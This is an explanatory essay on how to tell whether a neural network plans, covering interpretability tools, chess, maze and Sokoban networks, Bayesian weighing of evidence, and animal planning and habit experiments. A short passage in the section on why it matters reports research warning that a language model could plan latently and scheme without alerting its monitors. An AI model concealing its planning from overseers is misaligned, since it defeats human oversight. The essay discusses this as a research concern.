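# What evidence should convince us that a neural network is planning

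## What is claimed when we say that a network plans

Planning is choosing what to do now by considering what one will do, or what will happen, later. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from rules that a programmer wrote, so reading its code cannot settle whether it plans. Researchers have claimed planning for networks that play chess, push boxes around a puzzle board and write rhyming verse. How good each claim is depends on what "plans" means in it and on what else could have produced the same performance.

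Two programs could each control a simulated mouse that starts in the bottom left corner of a maze, with cheese at the exit in the top right. One traces every route on the map, counts the steps and takes the shortest. The other learned a single habit in training, which is to take the open corridor that points most nearly towards the exit at each junction. If that corridor is the right one at all five junctions in a maze, both programs make the same turns, and recordings of their runs would be identical. If the corridor is then blocked a little way past the fourth junction, so that only a detour leads to the cheese, the route-tracing program takes the detour and the one with the habit walks into the dead end.

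So the two programs behave differently in some mazes but the same in many others. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be intelligent and the other not intelligent at all because of how they process information. Block was writing about intelligence rather than planning, and a real network's habits usually do fail in some situations. But a tester has to find one of those situations or examine the network's internal processing.

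It can be hard to tell whether a network is planning or using a shortcut, a learned rule that gives the right action from present cues without considering the future. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reward to train a network to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The network may have used a shortcut, but a network that planned a route to the corner would have done the same. The experiment therefore shows where the network was heading but not how it chose its route.

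### Plans, look-ahead and search

A plan is a representation of future actions or outcomes that guides what the network does now. Look-ahead means using information about future steps to choose the present one, whether or not the network compares alternatives. Search also requires the network to generate several possible plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and choose among them.

People often have plans without having searched for them. Someone who walks home by the only route she knows, and crosses the road early because the bridge is on the far side, has a plan that shapes her steps, but she has not compared it with any alternative. If she also considers the route along the canal, judges it slower and rejects it, she has searched.

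Researchers use "planning" to mean different things. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separated plans from search partly because an earlier group had said that the same kind of network plans without defining planning precisely. (Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable.) Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They note that this is close to how the term is used in classical AI, where planning means looking for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and in neuroscience, where it means selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Researchers in reinforcement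 learning, or training by reward, usually also require a world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond, but Bush and colleagues accept any means of prediction.

For language models, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, do not require a model to evaluate plans. They ask whether a representation of a coming word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. A network could pass their test and fail the one that Bush and colleagues set.

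### Looking inside a network

Most of the evidence that a network plans comes from a few tools. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes one at a time.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, such as the move after next. Researchers also use three tools that, unlike probes, intervene in the network's computation. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input to see how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the network towards a concept or an action. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

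In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids, halfway through one of the cheese-seeking networks. They found 11 grids that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in those grids with activations from other mazes and checked which move the network preferred at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation by hand often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This is good evidence that the network uses a record of where the cheese is. It is not yet evidence of a plan, because the position of the cheese can be read from the current maze without looking ahead.

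### Four claims, from weak to strong

"The network plans" can stand for any of four claims:

1. The network encodes a future action or outcome.
2. The encoding causes that action or outcome to come about.
3. The encoding shapes the steps in between.
4. The network compares alternatives by their predicted outcomes.

A network can encode a later token without planning it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, though the task requires no planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line had begun. Yet patching those activations redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others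 still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and did not use what they had encoded at the line break.

An encoding of a target word can help cause that word without affecting any of the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", another of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". Ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later, but it would write "is" either way. Hanna and Ameisen call the causal link to a particular later word forward planning, and they call choosing the words in between so that they lead there backward planning. When completing couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models they tested showed forward planning without clear signs of backward planning. Steering towards a new rhyme often changed the end of the line, but the new words before it prepared for that rhyme no better than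 the old ones had.

Their simplest example of an encoding that does affect the words leading up to its target is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest Qwen-3 model whose internals they examined, with 14 billion parameters, continues with "an" because it already represents "accountant". When they ablated that representation, "an" became less likely. The model could do this without comparing "accountant" with "bookkeeper" to see which made the better sentence. The same is largely true of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents a rhyme in advance and builds the line towards it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting, which seems generous, because a goal represented in advance can shape a whole line without the model considering any other goal. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that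 predicts moves about 50 steps ahead, and editing the plan changed the moves. They found no search, but expressed low confidence in that negative finding.

Some systems certainly compare alternatives, because programmers built the comparison in. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero run a tree search that tries out many lines of play, AlphaZero with the rules of the game supplied and MuZero with a model it has learned. It is an open question whether training alone can produce such a process inside a network's activations, but there are hints that it can. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that a chess network considers several move sequences. In a Sokoban network, according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), competing paths suppress one another until one is left. This process can select the worse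 alternative, since in a specially prepared level a path of 13 steps beat one of 7.

The claims are ordered by their strength in practice, but a stronger claim doesn't logically imply the weaker ones. For example, a program that compares only the immediate results of its possible next moves satisfies the claim about alternatives but not the claim about shaping the steps in between, because there are no such steps.

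### What else could produce the behaviour

The simplest alternative explanation to planning is memory. A network that has stored the right answer for each situation doesn't need to look ahead, so we should test it on situations that were not in its training data. Chess makes this easy because almost every game soon reaches a new position. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested networks on 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of whose starting positions appeared in the training data. Their largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, so memorised positions cannot explain the result.

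New situations are much less useful for ruling out shortcuts, because a rule can apply to positions nobody has seen before. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, mention the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn to play forks purely from how they look on the board. One such rule would soon fail, but a network can hold a vast number of them, and some evidence suggests that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. Ruling out a single shortcut therefore doesn't rule out many shortcuts working together.

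Values learned in advance are the most awkward rival explanation, because the planning may have happened earlier and somewhere else. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take about 8,864 days to compute without parallel machines. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the winning chances that Stockfish assigned to a move. The program plays by scoring each legal move and choosing the best. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess.

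This program does compare its options by a predicted result, but it never works out the positions that would follow. Each score comes straight from the network, which learned to score from an engine that had done the searching. Psychologists and AI researchers make a related distinction between model-free choice, which relies on values learned from past reward, and model-based choice, which relies on predicting what actions will lead to. Searching at the time of choice still improves play. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's value network scored 1992 on its own, while the full program, with 400 simulated lines of play per move, scored 2470.

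However, "no explicit search" describes the program around the network, and we can infer little from it about the computation inside. Jenner and colleagues studied the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with the engine's tree search switched off, so that the network picked each move in a single pass. In hard puzzles that the network solved, they found that it represented the move it would make after the opponent's reply, and that its choice of current move depended on this representation. Strong play without a search program therefore shows that such a program is unnecessary, but not that the network itself doesn't look ahead.

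### How much a result should count

Networks that plan often behave like networks that don't, so knowing that a planner would pass a test is not enough. We also need to know how much better planning predicts the result than the rival explanations do.

Suppose the odds are even that a network plans or uses a shortcut, and that 90% of planners and 60% of shortcut users would pass some test. The network passes. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability on new evidence, gives

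P(plans | passed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

Passing this test raises the probability only from 50% to 60%, even though the test sounded demanding. For a test that 90% of planners but only 5% of shortcut users pass, the same calculation gives 0.9 / 0.95, or about 95%. Planners pass both tests at the same rate, so the improvement comes entirely from more shortcut users failing the second test.

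In both sums, the strength of the evidence is given by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the network plans divided by its probability if it does not. The ratio is 1.5 for the weak test and 18 for the strong one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, the absolute size of the two probabilities is irrelevant to the strength of the evidence. Passing a very hard test that 9% of planners and 6% of shortcut users pass is exactly as strong evidence as passing the weak test, which 90% and 60% pass. The classical school of statistics rejects this account of evidence, but it explains why an impressive score can be weak evidence of planning.

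The starting odds matter too. If only one network in ten plans, passing the strong test raises the probability to about 67%, while passing the weak one raises it to only 14%. A tester can't make up for a weak test by repeating it. Seven or eight independent passes at a ratio of 1.5 would equal one at 18, but these passes are not independent, because the habit that got the mouse through one maze will get it through the next one like it.

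Failing a test is also only partial evidence against planning. If the odds were even beforehand, failing the weak test lowers the probability of planning to 20%, but not to zero, because one planner in ten fails it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences override look-ahead, so the network can look ahead and still make a wrong move.

The weak point in this calculation is the 5% figure for the rivals. "It uses some shortcut" covers many hypotheses, and the figure is only as good as the tester's list of shortcuts. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ran a similar calculation in *Agents and Devices*, using a triangle that moved around a small grid with coloured balloons. Starting from even odds, they compared "agents", which head for a balloon, with "devices", which react only to the square in front of them and their own last move. A path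 that followed the walls favoured the devices, while a direct run to the magenta balloon favoured the agents by more than 900 to 1 (6.85 on a logarithmic scale).

That evidence is overwhelming when the rivals are limited to information about one square. The devices did not include a rule such as "take the corridor that points towards the magenta balloon", which might have predicted the run about as well as the agents did. The long dispute over planning in animals has also been largely about which rival explanations an experiment failed to rule out. Being an agent in this sense is also not the same as planning. Orseau and colleagues point out that the move-choosing network of the Go program AlphaGo is entirely reactive and plays at a high level without tree search, yet the simplest description of it is still that it wants to win.

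### Why it matters which it is

A network that plans may cope with a maze, or another task, unlike any in its training, where a network relying on a shortcut would fail. The same ability makes its mistakes worse. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system that fails through incompetence risks accidents, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. A language model may also plan in its activations without the planning appearing in its text. Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning, and warn that it could let a model scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it. They saw little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but what they did see increased with model size.

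## How tests of future planning in animals were challenged

Psychologists had to distinguish planning in animals from simpler causes of the same behavior long before anyone asked whether neural networks plan. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn eats better in winter, but it may be following an inborn routine without any notion of winter. Since animals can't explain their behavior, researchers have tried to design tests that only an animal that considers the future would pass. They have reported successes with apes, jays, ravens and crows, but for nearly every one, somebody has found a way to get the same result without planning.

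### Two standards for planning

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that nonhuman animals cannot act for a need they do not currently feel. On this view, an animal that has eaten its fill cannot prepare for tomorrow's hunger. A test of the hypothesis therefore has to separate the present need from the future one. For example, if a bird that has had enough of peanuts still stores some for the morning, its present appetite can't be the reason.

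Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain the reasoning behind this test. An animal that imagines experiencing a future scene should feel some of the drives it would have in that scene, and those drives could influence what it does now. But they think the test is too narrow. Other researchers have argued that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an animal imagines the future. Humans are not very good at it either, since people who shop while hungry buy too much. A chimpanzee that works out a route to a fig tree might well be planning, even if it already wants the figs.

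The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a different standard, the spoon test, based on a story. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, her favourite, but she can't have any because she didn't bring a spoon. The next night she goes to bed holding a spoon. *Children's mental time travel into the future* (2024) describes experiments based on this story. A child meets a problem without having the item needed to solve it, such as a key for a locked box. Later, in another place, the child chooses one of several items to take back to the problem. Children pass from about age four.

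According to *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026), Tulving required the need to arise in a different place or context. This excludes a simple response to something in view, since no pudding in the bedroom prompts the girl to reach for a spoon. It does not exclude acting on a present appetite. A hungry raven that picks up a tool for a box it cannot see may pass the spoon test, but this is not evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the raven is already hungry.

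### Apes and ravens that saved tools

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave a version of the spoon test to five bonobos and five orangutans (the numbers come from Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*). They trained the apes to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects. The ape had to go to a waiting room while the experimenters removed everything it had left behind. An hour later it could return, and it could get the food if it had brought the right tool. The apes saved suitable tools more often than the baseline rate, and did so again when the wait was 14 hours. In a third experiment, they succeeded even though they did not see the apparatus when choosing a tool.

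Another explanation is that the apes simply liked the tool, because it had got them food in training and continued to do so during the experiment, while the other objects never had. Mulcahy and Call tried to rule this out with a fourth experiment, in which apes were rewarded for bringing the tool back but had nothing to use it on. Apes that carried tools only because carrying them was rewarded should have done so here too, but apes new to the study returned with the tool in just 2 of 16 trials.

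Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, extended the work to five hand-raised ravens, four in each of two tasks. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so an inborn routine was an unlikely explanation. In one task, a raven dropped a stone into an apparatus to release food. In the other, it traded a token to a person for food. The birds first learned how the stone and the token worked, and could find out that other objects, the distractors, did nothing.

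Before the first test, each raven saw the baited apparatus, or met a person asking for the token, when it had nothing to use or trade. An hour later, it chose an item from a tray in a different place. In two of the experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food that the bird could eat at once.

| Experiment | On the tray with the useful object | Wait before use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
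| 1 | Three distractors | 15 minutes | Tool chosen and used in 78.6% of trials; 143 of 144 tokens chosen |
| 2 | Three distractors | 17 hours | Chosen and used in 88.8% of tool trials and 95.8% of token trials |
| 3 | Distractors and a small food reward | 15 minutes | Tool chosen in 73.8% of trials, token in 73.2% |
| 4 | Distractors and a small food reward | Almost none | Tool or token chosen in every trial |

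When the tray held the small reward but no tool or token, the ravens took the food every time. So they wanted it, though in the third experiment they usually passed it up for something better later. Because they had an appetite for food when they chose, the experiment cannot count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

### How a tool gains value without look-ahead

Critics had said that the apes and ravens might have learned to value the right object. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) built a model of this explanation and used it to simulate both studies.

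The model stores two kinds of value. One, v(S→B), is the value of responding to a stimulus S with a behaviour B, such as picking up a stone on seeing it. The other, w(S), is the learned value of the stimulus itself. Each stimulus also has a fixed inborn value, u(S), which is positive for food and zero for a stone. When the animal meets S, does B and arrives at a new stimulus S′, both learned values change:

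Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The symbol Δ means "the change in", and α is the learning rate, the share of the gap that one experience closes. Lind allows a different rate in each equation but sets both to 0.2. The first equation adjusts the value of an action towards the value of whatever it led to. The second does the same for the stimulus that came before, so a stimulus that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers rely on this when they sound a clicker before each treat, until the animal will work for the click alone.

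A third equation turns the values into choices:

Pr(S→B) = exp(β × v(S→B)) / Σ exp(β × v(S→B′))

The sum runs over all the behaviours B′ available to the animal. If β is zero, the animal chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the behaviour with the highest value.

Suppose a raven is learning the stone task. As in Lind's simulations, food is worth 6, β is 1 and every v starts at 1. For simplicity, w starts at 0 and actions carry no penalty, though Lind includes a small one. Each training trial has two steps. The raven first picks up the stone and arrives at the apparatus. It then uses the stone there and gets food.

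In the first trial, picking up the stone leads to an apparatus that has no value yet, so the value of picking up the stone drops from 1 to 0.8. Using the stone then produces food, which raises the apparatus's value to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. In the second trial, picking up the stone leads to the apparatus, which is now worth 1.2, so the value of picking up the stone rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88, and the stone itself gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Value passes back from the food to the apparatus and then to the stone.

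| Trials completed | Value of the apparatus | Value of the stone | Value of picking up the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 2.98 | 3.15 |

Lind lists a minimum of eight trials for the ravens' stone training, after which the value of picking up the stone is 3.15. If the raven has also handled each distractor five times without reward, the value of picking one up has fallen to 0.33. When the raven is then offered the stone and three distractors, the chance that it takes the stone is exp(3.15) / (exp(3.15) + 3 × exp(0.33)), or about 85%, against 25% for a random choice. If a snack worth 2 is added, the raven still takes the stone about 67% of the time and the snack only 21%, which looks like self-control.

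In this calculation, the raven takes the stone because of a value it stored during training, and nothing refers to the future. It would make the same choice if the experimenter had thrown the apparatus away in the meantime. The choice is model-free, and the same alternative explanation makes it hard to interpret a chess network trained on an engine's evaluations.

Both equations are needed. Without the second, the apparatus never acquires any value, so the value of picking up the stone falls to 0.17 after eight trials and the raven takes it only 22% of the time. Lind's simulations with the first equation alone failed in the same way and reproduced neither study. This matters because Lind complains that researchers who say they have controlled for associative learning have often considered only its simplest forms.

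In runs of the full model, 500 simulated animals chose the right objects well above chance. The model also reproduced some finer details, such as the ravens doing better than the apes because they had had more training, and the ravens' performance dipping in the third experiment and being nearly perfect in the fourth. It underestimated the ravens' performance in the stone task. Its worst fit was to the apes' fourth experiment, where the real apes brought the tool back less often than the simulated ones. Lind points out that a larger penalty for useless actions would narrow the gap, but that would be an adjustment made after seeing the result. The experiment is still evidence against the model, though weak evidence because it involved few apes.

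### The case for the ravens

Kabadayi and Osvath had anticipated part of this objection. Three of their ravens did both tasks and two did one each, so there were eight first trials. In all eight, the bird chose the useful object before it could have learned that this choice would be rewarded after a delay. They also argued that an object with a fixed value of its own should be equally attractive however long the wait, but the ravens chose it far more often in the fourth experiment than in the third.

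Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defended the conclusion against critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. Lind quotes the definition from their reply, under which an animal plans flexibly if it makes decisions about a future it cannot currently perceive, in a kind of task it is not predisposed to perform.

The first trials are strong evidence against random choice but weak evidence against learned value. With one chance in four on each trial, a bird choosing at random would get all eight right once in 65,536 attempts. In the worked example, the raven takes the stone 85% of the time on its first test. For the token, the same calculation gives about 99% after the 35 training trials that the real birds had. This value learner would therefore get all four stone trials and all four token trials right about half the time. A planner that never made a mistake would be only twice as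 likely to produce that result.

Lind's model accounts for the fourth experiment too, in which every choice led straight to food. When there was a delay, a raven had to take the useful object twice for each reward, once from the tray and again after the wait. The ravens also did the fourth experiment last, so they had the most rewarded practice by then.

Osvath and Kabadayi define planning by what the animal manages to do. Their definition doesn't settle the matter, because Lind's model satisfies it. The model makes choices that lead to food out of sight, in tasks for which it has no predisposition, but it can't simulate outcomes. If a plan has to represent a future action or outcome, the model makes these choices without a plan.

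### A choice between several useful tools

Experiments with children support the objection about value. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects. They had reason to value both, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at chance, even though they remembered which problem they had seen. A four-year-old who passes the usual spoon test may therefore be picking the only attractive object on offer.

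Boeckle and colleagues, who included researchers from both sides of the dispute, designed their crow experiment to address this weakness. They taught the birds to use three tools, each with its own apparatus: a stick for a tube, a stone for a collapsing platform and a hook for a food dispenser. They then taught the crows the order of events using only the tube. A crow saw the baited apparatus for a minute, waited five minutes in the next compartment, chose one object from a tray, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes later.

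In the test, the crow saw either the platform or the dispenser. The tray held all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. A crow that chose by past reward should have taken the stick, which had earned the most food in the preceding training. The right choice was the stone in some trials and the hook in others, so no fixed preference could succeed in all of them.

Nine crows began training and four reached the test. Three of those passed, with 9, 7 and 7 correct choices out of 10, where guessing would give 2. The fourth got 3. The three passing scores are also better than we would expect if the birds had learned to ignore the ball and the apple and were guessing among the three tools.

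This is much better evidence than the raven study because the learned value of each object cannot explain it, though something weaker than planning still might. The crows had learned in training that stones go with the platform, so remembering a platform they saw five minutes earlier could have made the stone attractive even if they never thought about using it later. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely, given the delays, but do not rule it out. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the bird before it chooses; a crow that was planning should then take the apple.

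### Jays that stocked the room without breakfast

Lind's model does not cover food storing, or caching, in which birds may rely on specialised memory and inborn tendencies. Yet the best-known challenge to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis comes from birds that cache. In 2007 Raby and colleagues reported an experiment in which scrub-jays spent each of six mornings in one of two compartments. They always found breakfast in one compartment but got nothing for two hours in the other. On the sixth evening the jays could cache food in both compartments for the first time, and they put more in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment each compartment offered a different breakfast, and the birds stored the food that each compartment usually lacked.

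*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) discusses two rival accounts of such results. According to the first, a jay that recovers its food remembers hiding it there, and the good outcome strengthens the habit of hiding that food in that place. This could explain several experiments in which jays stored a food they had just eaten too much of, because those birds had cached and recovered food more than once. It cannot explain the breakfast experiment, where the jays had only one chance to cache. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes the jays as caching every night, in which case the first account could also explain that experiment, but Amodio and colleagues state explicitly that the jays cached once.

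The second account is compensatory caching, in which jays may tend to put food wherever they have found less of it before. Spreading food out protects it from thieves, and wild crows have carried walnuts up to 2 kilometres from the tree before hiding them. A jay with this tendency would stock the room where it got no breakfast, without considering the next morning.

Amodio and colleagues designed a schedule for which the two explanations predict different behavior. Eurasian jays visited three compartments, A, B and C, in rotation for nine days. In one version, they found food every other day, starting on the first. By the end, a jay had found food twice in A, once in B and twice in C, so compensatory caching should lead it to store food in B. But if the pattern continued, the jay would be in A on day 10 and find no food, so a jay that plans for the next day should store food in A.

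The jays did neither. Six birds completed each of two experiments, and Amodio and colleagues compared how well various hypotheses explained where the birds put the food. The first experiment used two kinds of food and had no days without food. The hypothesis that each bird had its own favourite food and no preference among the compartments received a probability of 0.997. The second experiment used the schedule with and without food. The hypothesis that the birds spread food evenly across the compartments received a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning.

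These results don't show that jays can't plan. Each bird had a single test trial per experiment, and in the first experiment one bird stored nothing and another stored one item. The jays had only 15 minutes in a compartment each morning, compared with two hours for the scrub-jays, and they had to track two cycles at once. Amodio and colleagues rule out only very large effects of planning or compensation in their design. Their study did leave the 2007 result without support from a similar experiment in another species. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) mentions another failure, with Canada jays. But the field hasn't settled on a sceptical view. Zentall still counts the jay, ape and raven results as evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

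### Is the simpler explanation likelier?

Sceptics about animal planning often appeal to Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under this rule, we should not explain an action by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it. The rule implies that we should not credit the ravens with planning once Lind's model reproduces their choices. Morgan later added that the rule doesn't exclude a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

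The objection is that a simpler mechanism is not always more likely. Animals did not necessarily evolve to use the process that is easiest for us to describe. It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. Planning would account for all the jay results that Amodio and colleagues set out to explain, whereas a sceptic has to invoke both learning at recovery and compensatory caching, because neither is enough alone. Similarly, in a neural network, thousands of stored patterns may be no simpler than one procedure for looking ahead.

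A sceptic can reasonably start with lower odds on planning because animals are known to learn by association, as most vertebrates and invertebrates do, while their capacity to simulate the future is disputed. This reason rests on evidence about animals rather than on simplicity, and it affects only the starting odds. Suppose a sceptic gives the ravens a 10% chance of being planners and an enthusiast gives them 50%. If the results of the ravens' eight first trials are twice as likely if they plan as if they don't, the sceptic should move to about 18% and the enthusiast to 67%. They still disagree because the experiment provided only weak evidence, which arguing about the canon can't strengthen.

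Lind's more practical reason for taking associative models seriously is that researchers can run them and find out if they are wrong. The explanation that an animal imagined the future rarely predicts specific results, such as how often the animal will choose the tool on the third trial.

### What a better test needs

The task should be new to the individual animal in whatever respect the rival explanation depends on. Ravens as a species don't barter, but these ravens had exchanged a token 35 times before the test. The jays had only one chance to cache, which was a better kind of novelty because it ruled out learning from recovered food, though not an inborn tendency to spread food around. The crows knew every tool and apparatus, but in the delayed sequence they had previously encountered only the tube, not the platform or the dispenser.

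Experimenters should report first trials separately, because success on later trials may come from rewards earned during the test. What an animal learned beforehand could still affect its first trial, so experimenters also have to say what its earlier training would lead it to choose. One trial per animal gives very little data, so they need to test more animals. Repeating trials with the same few animals would again let them learn from rewards during the test.

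In the ape and raven studies, correct choices kept earning food, which kept the right object's value to the animals high. Lind recommends withholding rewards during the test, as experimenters do in outcome devaluation, where they make a reward worthless and check whether the animal still works for it. The crow researchers' proposed control, destroying the apparatus, would remove the future need without changing what the animal has learned about the tools. With a trained neural network, the tester can at least stop updating the weights before the test begins.

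Finally, the rival explanation should be an explicit model whose predictions are worked out before the data come in. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) take this approach to caching in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*. Their model includes hunger, memory and learned habits, and they write out the experimental procedures formally so that models can be tested on them. The rivals should include mundane explanations. In the first Eurasian jay experiment, planning did roughly 100 times better than compensatory caching, entirely because of one bird, Lisbon. Comparing only those two hypotheses would have given strong evidence that jays plan, when the birds were mostly storing the food they liked.

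## Telling goal-directed choice from habit in animals and their brains

A rat's lever pressing is goal-directed if the rat presses because it expects food and wants it. It is a habit if the rat presses only because pressing has been rewarded before. Goal-directed and habitual rats can press at the same rate as long as nothing changes, so experimenters change how much the animal wants the food, or what an action leads to, and see whether the behaviour changes before the animal can learn from new results.

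### Making the reward worthless

The standard method is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the others to dislike the free food. Experimenters do this by injecting a rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, around the time it eats the food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those that had learned to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the others.

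The comparison group matters because a rat that has recently been ill might press less for any food. Both groups had developed an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong.

The last step, testing without food, separates a goal-directed rat from one with a habit. Suppose a rat chooses by stored values, as in Lind's model of the ravens, with a learning rate of 0.2. Pressing has reached a value of 5, and the illness changes the food's value from 6 to −6. Since the rat wasn't pressing when it learned to dislike the food, pressing keeps its value of 5. If the lever delivered food during the test, a single press would lower that value to 5 + 0.2 × (−6 − 5) = 2.8, and the rat would soon press less without having predicted anything. When no food comes, a press lowers the value only to 4, and by the same amount in both groups.

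Real rats have shown this pattern. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with an aversion to the food kept pressing the lever as much as other rats while it delivered nothing. They visited the food tray less, so they had acquired the aversion. Once pressing delivered the food again, one of the two groups with the aversion pressed less. If the researchers had run only that last test, they could have mistaken a punished habit for goal-directed action.

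The same action can also change from goal-directed to habitual. Adams later let rats earn either 100 or 500 rewards before devaluing the food. Rats that had earned 100 pressed less afterwards, while those that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. So a devaluation result shows what controls a behaviour after a certain amount of training, rather than what the animal is capable of.

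Failing the test doesn't always mean the action is a habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. After one injection of lithium chloride, the rats did less of the action nearest the sugar but no less of the earlier one. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test did less of the earlier action too. Apparently, the rats had to find out that the sugar now tasted bad before this could affect the earlier action. A tester therefore has to check that the animal knows the new value, and where the measured action comes in the sequence.

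### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only one brief test per animal, because it soon learns that the lever no longer works. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that repeats a similar test hundreds of times.

A person first chooses between two symbols, labeled here as left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, either of which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning, but the 70% and 30% chances of reaching each screen stay fixed.

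The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on blue through a rare transition, and wins. A model-free chooser credits the left choice for the win and goes left again. A model-based chooser concludes that blue has become more attractive and goes right, because right usually leads to blue.

| What happened after choosing left | Model-free chooser next | Model-based chooser next |
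|---|---|---|
| Pink (common), win | More likely to choose left | More likely to choose left |
| Pink (common), no win | Less likely to choose left | Less likely to choose left |
| Blue (rare), win | More likely to choose left | Less likely to choose left |
| Blue (rare), no win | Less likely to choose left | More likely to choose left |

To see this in numbers, let every value start at 0.5 and the learning rate be 0.5. After the win on blue, the model-free chooser raises left to 0.75 and leaves right at 0.5. The model-based chooser raises blue to 0.75 instead and works out both options from the transition probabilities:

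left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

Seventeen people each did 201 trials, and as a group they used both methods. They tended to repeat choices that had ended in a win, but this tendency also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

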